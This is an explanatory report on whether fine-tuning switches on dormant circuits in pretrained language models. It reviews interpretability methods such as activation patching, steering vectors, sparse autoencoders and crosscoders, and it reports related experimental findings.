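# Dormant circuits in language models and whether fine-tuning activates them

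## What is a dormant circuit supposed to be?

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. During post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or work through problems step by step. According to the dormant-circuit hypothesis, the pretrained model already contains internal pathways that it rarely uses, and post-training switches these on and strengthens them instead of building new ones.

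In this report, a circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together cause a particular behaviour. It is dormant, or latent, if it is present in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) but has little effect on outputs in ordinary use. "Dormant circuit" is not a standard technical term, and the idea did not come from a single paper.

### Inside a transformer

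Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms of a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself and only carries information between layers. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so different layers can pass information along different directions without much interference.

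A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Within each head, the query-key circuit determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the output-value circuit determines what it takes from them and adds to the stream. The MLP then works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes MLPs as the place where more abstract processing happens, and as difficult to interpret. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

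Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text. They vary from text to text, while the weights change only during training. A dormant circuit would be present in the weights but contribute little to the activations that determine the output.

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic unit of a neural network is the feature, a property the network detects, such as a curve at a certain angle. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes that direction is a single neuron, but many neurons respond to unrelated things; one in their network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They define a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, such as the connections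 that combine curve detectors into a circle detector.

Researchers often describe circuits in language models in terms of larger parts, such as whole attention heads. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B a list of objects in seven lettered boxes and asked what one box contained. They traced the answer to 72 attention heads in four groups, which pass along the position of the right box until the last group attends to the object. To test this circuit, they replaced the output of every other head with its average value. The 72 heads still answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the whole model, while random sets of the same size answered almost none correctly.

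### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces the base model. Fine-tuning means training it further, which developers mostly do in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses; this is called distillation when a stronger model wrote the examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts with a reward, such as one point for a correct final answer, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

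A typical pipeline applies these methods in sequence. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies one example, the Tulu-3 models, stage by stage. Their developers started with the base model Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it on 939,000 examples, then applied DPO, and then RL with automatically checkable rewards. Any of these stages can change all the weights. LoRA, which needs less computing power and memory, leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small low-rank change to them (one that can be written as a product of two thin matrices).

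### Tools for finding and testing circuits

The most direct way to test a component is ablation, which means overwriting its activations with zeros, or with their average over many texts, and seeing whether the behaviour breaks. Activation patching is more targeted because it overwrites them with activations from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

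The direction of the swap determines what activation patching tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse tests what is necessary to maintain it. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, and damaging A alone does not change it.

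The either-or case occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which normally take no part in a task but start performing it when an experimenter disables the heads that usually do. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Backup heads are one of the clearest known examples of dormant components, and patching one component at a time can overlook them. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies what this method misses in an idealised setting with affine connections (linear ones plus a constant). In that setting, patching single sites cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic interactions between two sites, or 71.4% with five sites.

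In steering, the experimenter adds a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to induce or suppress a behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin used multiple-choice questions where the prompt hints at a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." At layer 12, they took the difference between the SFT model's activations and the base model's, and added it to the base model. On 120 test items, the steered base model chose the hinted option 87% of the time, against 78% for the SFT model. Adding a random direction did not raise the rate. The experiment changed no weights, so whatever turned the added vector into a wrong answer was already in the base model, but the vector came partly from the SFT model. The steered model was also worse at the questions in general, answering 40% correctly without the hint, against 79% for the SFT model.

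Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find directions without knowing in advance what to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as a small two-layer network that encodes a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which may be active at once, and learns to rebuild the original activations from that list. Ideally, each entry in the list corresponds to a feature a person can interpret. Some information is lost in the rebuilding. When one team ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an SAE with 16 million entries, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

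The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it is trained on. SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. In a search for dormant features, a feature's absence from an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Four claims and two rivals

The hypothesis combines four claims, and any of them can fail without the others.

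1. Presence: the base model already contains the circuit.
2. Under-use: the circuit has little effect on the base model's outputs in ordinary use.
3. Switching on: post-training makes the circuit affect outputs.
4. Consolidation: further training makes the circuit stronger, more reliable or more compact.

A circuit can be present without being under-used, as with the box-tracking heads in Llama-7B. The base model already relies on that circuit for its 66% accuracy, so fine-tuning that improves the circuit strengthens a working mechanism rather than activating a dormant one. A dormant circuit may also stay dormant if training improves the behaviour by some other route. And a circuit might switch on after very light training without being consolidated afterwards.

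The main alternative to presence is creation, where training produces a mechanism that the earlier model did not contain. Another alternative is new composition, where training connects old parts in a new way. Suppose one group of heads computes where an object is and another could fetch an object from a given position, but the second group reads from directions that the first never writes to. Training that links the two groups makes a new circuit from existing parts. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) gives some support to this account, reporting that new circuits emerge during fine-tuning and that changed connections matter more than changed components. Since a circuit includes its connections, new composition counts against presence, though someone who looked only at the list of components would count it as evidence for presence.

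### A gate with a signal behind it

A small calculation shows how these possibilities differ. Suppose a pathway carries a signal s towards some behaviour, and a gate g between 0 and 1 scales that signal. The rest of the model gives a competing output a logit of c. The behaviour then has probability sigmoid(g × s − c), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Let s = 4 and c = 2.

With a signal of 4 and the gate at 0.1, the probability is sigmoid(0.4 − 2) = 0.17. Switching on means opening the gate, here to 0.9, which raises the probability to sigmoid(3.6 − 2) = 0.83 without changing the pathway behind the gate. If training then raises the signal from 4 to 6, the probability becomes 0.97, which is consolidation. If the signal is 0, the probability stays at sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 whatever the gate setting, and only training that builds a signal can change it.

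The formula also gives a reason to expect training to switch on a circuit where a signal already exists. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how strongly the result depends on it. Here the result depends on the gate with strength s, which starts at 4, and on the signal with strength g, which starts at 0.1, so training at first moves the gate much faster than the signal. With no signal, the strengths are 0 and 0.1, so the gate does not move at first and the signal has to grow from zero. Real networks have no single number that acts as the gate, and the comparison would change if the two quantities had different scales, so the argument only makes the hypothesis plausible.

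We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these happened. The probability also ends at 0.83 if the model builds a signal of 4 from nothing behind a gate already at 0.9, or if the gate stays at 0.1 while the competing logit falls from 2 to −1.2. In the second case the pathway contributes little, because the probability would still be 0.77 without any signal.

Some attention heads in pretrained models act somewhat like gates. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head dormant on a given token if it adds very little to the residual stream there, and active if it adds a lot. This is the nearest established technical use of "dormant". A dormant head puts most of its attention on one token, usually the first in the text, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head copies almost nothing. In a one-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained on an artificial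 text-copying task, the head was active at the three characters that called for copying and dormant at the rest. In Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

The input text alone can activate that head, without any training. Whether a head counts as under-used therefore depends on the texts used to test it. A researcher who tested the model only on Wikipedia would call this head unused, even though a programmer would rely on it daily. It also depends on the measure. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier work judged heads by their attention weights alone, and proposes scores that also take in the value vectors and the head's output. It checks whether the heads are dormant by zeroing all the supposedly dormant ones at once and seeing whether performance on a benchmark suffers.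 Even a head that passes this check is a single component, not a whole dormant circuit for a particular behaviour.

### From superficial alignment to elicitation

The best-known precursor of the hypothesis is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, their word for post-training, mainly teaches it which formats to use with users. They reasoned that a small set of examples should therefore be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 curated prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and had people compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. The raters judged the fine-tuned model's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's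 Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. However, these results measure preferences between answers and provide little evidence about where a hard skill comes from.

*How does fine-tuning affect your model?* examined the mechanisms by which fine-tuning either creates new capabilities or modulates existing ones, and found that in small synthetic models it rarely alters the underlying capabilities. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reported strong assistant behaviour from base models without fine-tuning, using examples in the prompt.

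Most objections to the hypothesis concerned harder tasks. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning keeps improving with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when only its final output projection changes. Changing that projection was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but it fell short on grade-school mathematics and a test of truthfulness.

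Part of the disagreement over the superficial alignment hypothesis was about what it meant. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observed that nobody had defined it precisely, and that its supporters argued from three different facts: fine-tuning needs few examples, it can work by training under 1% of the parameters (as with LoRA), and sometimes a good prompt is enough without it. They proposed one measure for all three. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain training data, a LoRA update or a prompt. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

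By this measure, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. None of the three base models tested scored above 29.6% without a program. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach the best available score. After post-training, bits beyond the first ten thousand barely improved the score. These figures are upper bounds, since a shorter program may always exist, and the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems, which could explain some of the drop in the number of bits needed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues thus give a precise sense in which post-training makes an ability easier to reach, but a short program does not identify the circuit it activates.

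More recent discussion speaks of elicitation, getting a model to show an ability it already has by prompting, steering or light training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the usual objective in RL, which rewards good responses and penalises drift from the base model. Its ideal solution gives each response y to a prompt x the probability

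q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the base model's probability, R the reward, β the strength of the penalty and Z a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that starts out a thousand times rarer than a rival overtakes it once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds ln 1000, or about 6.9. A response with probability zero stays at zero, like the gate with no signal behind it.

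A transformer gives many token sequences at least a tiny probability, so a probability above zero is too weak a test of whether a model can produce a behaviour. Li and Liu define elicitation and creation by accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with a limited amount of sampling and search. Elicitation changes the probabilities of behaviours within that set, while creation changes the set itself. Neither the training method (SFT or RL) nor a better test score is enough to show which one took place, and much of the dispute over RL depends on this point.

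Accessible support concerns abilities, but writers often conflate claims about abilities with claims about directions and circuits. A direction in the activations is weaker evidence of a circuit than it may seem, because directions interact with a network's mechanisms but are not themselves mechanisms, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. A model can also have a circuit but lack the ability that depends on it. Suppose a problem takes twenty consecutive steps, each of which depends on the gated pathway of the toy example. With the gate at 0.1, the model completes all twenty less than once in a quadrillion attempts, so the ability is absent by the test of accessible support. With the gate at 0.9, it succeeds about once in forty attempts. Judged by behaviour, training has created an ability, although it only opened a gate in an existing circuit.

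## What would show that fine-tuning switched on an existing circuit?

Switching on an existing circuit and building a new one can produce the same outputs, so a researcher has to compare the internals of the base and fine-tuned models to tell which happened. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| The base model shows the ability under prompting or repeated sampling | Presence of the ability, and under-use if ordinary prompts rarely produce it |
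| A probe finds the relevant information in the base model's activations | Presence of the information, but not of a circuit that uses it |
| A direction taken from the base model induces the behaviour | Presence of whatever turns that direction into behaviour, and under-use |
| The same components are causally necessary before and after training | Presence, and switching on if their effect on ordinary outputs grows |
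| Copying components or activations between the two models transfers the behaviour | Presence and switching on, depending on what the researcher copies |

Consolidation needs a further comparison, of the same components at an early and a late stage of fine-tuning.

### Prompts and probes can supply the answer

The simplest problem with repeated sampling is that a model can succeed by luck. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so the rate of success within k samples (pass@k) needs to be compared with the rate expected from guessing.

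A prompt can also teach the model something. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a prompt can even supply the whole ability. They studied a transformer with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. For any function in a broad class, they constructed a soft prompt that makes this transformer approximate the function. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the input, which need not correspond to any words. With this prompt, the attention layer computes approximately

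f(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²).

This is an average of known answers yᵢ, weighted by how close the input x is to each example xᵢ, with h setting how quickly the weights decrease with distance. The prompt has one vector per example, so the prompt supplies the answers and the network only averages them. An ordinary written prompt holds much less information, and anyone can read it to check whether it reveals the method.

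Even a prompt that contains no hints may work through a different mechanism from fine-tuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared the effects of LoRA training and of putting four worked examples in the prompt, across 18 models. On seven behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the last word of the input, the average direction added by LoRA was almost at right angles to the one added by the examples (a median cosine of at most 0.04 at any depth). By the late layers, the resulting changes in the activations had partly converged, with cosines of about 0.5. A successful prompt is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of which circuit fine-tuning will use.

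A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. The probe can compute much of that property itself. Hsu and Lai cite older results showing that a single trained linear layer on top of frozen random layers can approximate a very wide range of functions. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), researchers trained only the embeddings and unembeddings (the maps from tokens to vectors and back) of random two-layer transformers. These models solved all four algorithmic tasks perfectly across ten random starts. Running the same probing procedure on an untrained copy of a model therefore gives a useful baseline. Even if the base model clearly beats that baseline, the information may be present in its activations without any later layer using it.

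### Optimised directions can add information

Steering is stronger evidence than probing because it changes what the model does, but the source of the vector matters. A researcher can train a vector until the behaviour appears or extract one, for instance by taking the difference between average activations with and without the behaviour. Gröger and colleagues did both. Their trained version, which they call a shift adapter, adds one fixed vector per layer to every input. On nine behaviours it scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.17 for the best of three extracted vectors. On 17 classification and question-answering tasks it reached 74.6% accuracy, about the same as LoRA's 74.5%, while the unadapted models scored 62.0%.

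The vector is the same for every input, so any difference between answers must come from the frozen model. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the expertise. Fourteen of their 18 models had already been through instruction tuning and preference training, which makes the result weaker evidence about pretraining, but it also held for the three with no instruction tuning.

However, a fixed vector can also store facts. One trained on a table of arbitrary pairs learned about 200 entries that the model could not have known. Testing on new examples reveals this storage. After training on 8 of the 26 keys in a lookup table, the adapter correctly answered 28% of the questions about those keys and 0.1% of the questions about the others. By contrast, when trained on 8 examples of a behaviour and tested on new instructions, it kept 59% to 68% of the gain it made with 80 examples.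 A stored list cannot explain this result, but the vector could still have learned a simple general rule, such as which label names a classification task expects.

The shift adapter can also fail where LoRA succeeds, which makes its successes more informative. Gröger and colleagues tried both on checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 writing systems, but the shift adapter could do so for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. We would expect this if LoRA had to build the ability at the earlier checkpoint but only had to switch it on at the later one.

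More than one direction may also produce the same behaviour. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained a set of steering vectors, froze it, trained another set at right angles to it, and so on. Several sets produced the target behaviour on their own, although later ones generally worked less well. So a direction that works in the base model may not be the one that fine-tuning uses.

Similar problems affect activation patching when a researcher trains a method to choose which part of an activation to copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can switch on a dormant pathway by accident. Suppose two inputs differ by Δ along a "disconnected" direction, which has no effect on the output. Along a second, "dormant" direction, which could affect the output, they have the same value. Copying along either direction alone does nothing. But copying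 along a mixture at angle α picks up the difference from the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one, which changes by

Δ × sin α × cos α.

This is largest at 45°, where it equals Δ/2. The output then shifts, although the model itself used neither direction to tell these inputs apart. Here the patch reveals a pathway that could work, but gives no reason to think that training would ever use it. (Wu and colleagues dispute that the original example involved a dormant pathway.)

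Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of any learned patch with the effect of copying the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that, to first order, the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying one direction moves the output three times as far as copying everything, the remaining directions must push it back by twice the whole effect. They found such a threefold effect just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews. Across fourteen models, most of the excess just before the output disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole-activation effect instead of rewarding a larger one. A larger effect from a learned patch is therefore not better evidence of a circuit.

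### Random networks contain good subnetworks

Enough searching can uncover a working circuit in an untrained network. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). They gave every weight in a random network a score, kept the 30% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and trained the scores while leaving the weights unchanged. In a random Wide ResNet-50, this produced a subnetwork with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which matches a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size.

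They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If there are S subnetworks and each has a tiny probability q of being good, the probability that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network gets wider because S grows so quickly. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gives a proof that a large enough random network has a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network with bounded weights. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found similar subnetworks for translation. Using random weights plus a pretrained embedding layer, these reached 98% and 92% of a trained transformer's score on two benchmarks.

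The search gave the random image network its ability to recognise images. There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to choose 30% of 69 million weights, so the choice can carry up to 61 million bits. That is about 14,000 times the length of the program that was enough for grade-school mathematics in Olmo3-32B. Calling a circuit "present" therefore means little unless the researcher limits how much information the search may use.

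### Shared components need not mean a shared mechanism

Researchers can ablate components before and after training to test whether the behaviour depends on the same ones. This avoids the problem of added information, because ablation only removes it. But the test is harder to use on dormant circuits, because the base model rarely shows the behaviour that ablation is meant to disrupt. The researcher first has to bring the behaviour out, say with a prompt, and find the components it depends on. If fine-tuning switched on an existing circuit, these components should matter little for ordinary text in the base model but be necessary for the behaviour after fine-tuning.

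Even then, the overlap between the two circuits can mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. With each of two automatic methods, they picked the most important 10% of components for each example and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. When the components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the average difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method and 5.4 points with the other.

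The circuits share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. Across models, the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average (components in both circuits divided by components in either). An overlap of 0.5 between a base model's circuit and a fine-tuned model's would therefore be weak evidence that they are the same circuit. The choice of method also matters, since the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by just 0.23.

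Circuits made of single neurons are more specific to a task but less stable. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A base model and a fine-tuned model might therefore seem to use different circuits at this level only because the circuit varies from one question to the next.

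This affects how to interpret the box-tracking result in Llama-7B, which relies on a comparison with random sets of heads. A comparison with the heads used for an unrelated task would be a stricter test of whether the box-tracking heads are specific to box tracking.

### Moving parts between the two models

Transfer experiments can distinguish between cases that produce the same behaviour. In the earlier toy example, fine-tuning opens the gate, so copying only the fine-tuned gate into the base model produces the behaviour, while copying only the pathway behind it changes nothing. If the gate had already been at 0.9 and fine-tuning had built the signal instead, copying the gate would leave the probability at 0.12, and copying the pathway would raise it to 0.83.

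In a real model, a copied piece can contain both the switch and part of the mechanism, as may be true of the vector that made the Tulu-3 base model follow hints. It helps to also copy components in the other direction, from the base model into the fine-tuned one. If the fine-tuned model keeps the behaviour, training did not need to change those components. They might still be irrelevant to the behaviour, so the researcher also has to check that ablating them breaks it.

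### Features that only look new

The five tests start from a known behaviour, but researchers can also look for what changed by comparing the two models' features. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each text, it computes a single list of feature strengths, then rebuilds each model's activations from that list, using a separate direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model, fine-tuning appears to have introduced that feature.

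*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and finds that many features that appear new in the chat model are not. The original type of crosscoder gave 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most of them failed a test of whether they were specific to the chat model.

The errors come from the training penalty, which for each feature is its strength times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. If a feature contributes less to the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. The penalty also doesn't favor representing a shared concept with a shared feature. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 1 and a direction of length 1. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only feature and a base-only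 feature have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, so the crosscoder may split the concept into two features that each appear exclusive to one model.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how strongly each supposedly chat-only feature appeared in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. Under this rule, the shared solution uses one active feature and the split solution uses two, so training favours the shared solution. Most of the chat-only features that remained were specific to the chat model, including features for refusal and for false statements by the user. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that structure a chat, so the chat format accounts for part of the difference.

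They then added the chat-specific features to the base model's activations at the middle layer and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. The features clearly matter to the chat model's later layers, but we don't know whether the base model's own later layers could have used them.

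Even the corrected crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation is crucial here because fine-tuning would have created a new feature but could have merely switched on an old one.

Other designs change which errors are more likely. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for each model from the start. On artificial data with known answers, this design found more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it generally also gave more false positives. They also developed a check that translates a feature into the other model's activations with a learned linear map and tests whether steering with it has the same effect there. They used this check to compare Llama with Qwen. It would be a fairly direct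 test for dormant circuits if applied to a base model and its fine-tuned version, because a "new" feature that already steers the base model must act through something the base model contains.

### Narrowly fine-tuned models are poor stand-ins

Many experiments use "model organisms", models that researchers fine-tune to have an unusual property, often with data on a single topic. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders struggle with this narrow training, and that a version focused on what changes between the original and fine-tuned models found causally important directions in ten model organisms. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training also leaves unusually strong traces.

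Researchers measured how the activations of 33 model organisms (models fine-tuned to have a known property) differed from the original model's on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

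The likely cause of these traces is overfitting. When every training example has the same theme, a model can do better on them by representing that theme all the time. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text greatly weakened the traces, though in one model it also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

A strong, simple direction in a narrowly trained model may therefore reflect its uniform data more than how post-training usually works. Similar caution applies to the shift adapters, because each was trained on a single task or behaviour, where one fixed shift is most likely to be enough, while ordinary post-training mixes many tasks.

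### A checklist for reading a study

1. Is the "before" model a true base model, or has it already been through some post-training?
2. How much information could the prompt, probe, vector or search have added, and does the result hold on new examples?
3. Does the same procedure fail on an untrained network or an early checkpoint?
4. If a learned patch has a large effect, how does it compare with copying the whole activation?
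5. Do the circuits before and after training overlap more than circuits for unrelated tasks do, using the same method?
6. What happens when base-model components replace the fine-tuned ones, and the reverse?
7. If a feature looks new, did anyone try it in the base model?
8. Did the fine-tuning data cover many topics or just one?

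## Where would unused circuits come from, and do they last?

Pretraining strengthens a circuit only to the extent that the circuit changes the model's predictions. A circuit that never affected any output, like the pathway behind a closed gate in the toy example, would have little chance to form. A dormant circuit therefore probably affected predictions at some point in training. It may be active only on a rare kind of text, duplicate the work of another circuit, or have been in regular use until later training suppressed or replaced it.

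### Rare text and spare parts

A circuit for chess notation would be idle on nearly all web text, much as the Llama-2 head that responds to code is idle on Wikipedia. But if a behaviour is too rare, pretraining may not build a circuit for it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, with b as the letter to count 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the time. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b's, on data where many strings had exactly one more b than a. Models pretrained at 10% or 30% learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke this pattern. Those pretrained at 0.1% mostly learned a shortcut that failed on strings without the pattern.

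Circuits for more complex behaviours also need more exposure to form. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, where every symbol can expand in six ways. From the second level up, each further level took roughly six times as much data to learn. So rarity produces dormancy only when a behaviour is common enough for a circuit to form but too rare for the circuit to matter in ordinary use.

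Backup heads show that redundancy can also leave components idle. Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while tracing how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". One possible reason such heads form is dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes spares useful. But in 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, and called it the Hydra effect.

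A spare for a working circuit adds no new ability, so fine-tuning is unlikely to activate it unless training damages the main circuit, as in experiments that corrupt the name-identification circuit and let it recover. Redundancy is therefore a poor explanation of how fine-tuning could reveal a new skill.

### A wrapper over an intact circuit

Suppression is easier to test because a researcher can start with a known circuit and try to remove it. Jain and colleagues built some of their models with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so they knew the whole mechanism in advance. One compiled model had three blocks and counted a's by attending to them. Their other models, with about 3 million parameters each, learned five kinds of counting and indexing tasks from strings generated by an artificial grammar.

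After fine-tuning on b's with the shortcut available, the models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining quickly became unable to answer questions about a's. But the easiest way to exploit the shortcut is to keep counting a's and add one. If pretraining produced a function f that counts a's, fine-tuning only has to produce g(f(x)), where g adds one and is what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

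To look for the wrapper, they deleted the neurons whose weights and gradients suggested that removing them would most improve the counting of a's. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the lost ability and made the model worse at counting b's. A network of this shape has about 10,000 neurons in their sense (rows of its weight matrices), so choosing 15 of them takes only about 160 bits. The search itself could therefore have supplied little of the ability, unlike the search for good subnetworks in random image classifiers. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points.

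Other tests gave the same result. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers, and the compiled model still attended to a's after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. In another experiment, several tokens could each be used to prompt the same counting task, and fine-tuning used only one of them. The model could no longer count a's when prompted with that token, but it still counted them perfectly when prompted with another, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining.

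The last test was reverse fine-tuning, which means training the model on its original task again and measuring how quickly it recovers. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. For comparison, a model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's. That model trained at a higher learning rate, so the step counts understate the speed-up. The speed-up was smallest in the models with the clearest evidence of a wrapper.

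Jain and colleagues then tried to remove plot twists from the output of a 91-million-parameter model trained on children's stories by fine-tuning it only on stories without twists. In some versions they also mislabelled stories, either by adding the label "Twist" or by replacing the label "Foreshadowing" with it. Afterwards they retrained each model on stories with twists. The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist, as judged by a classifier with 92% accuracy. Ranges cover two learning rates.

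| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed | 44–69% | 81–88% | 75–81% | 82–94% |
| Twists removed, "Twist" label added to other stories | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Twists removed, "Twist" replacing "Foreshadowing" | 31–50% | 81–88% | 50–62% | 75–81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

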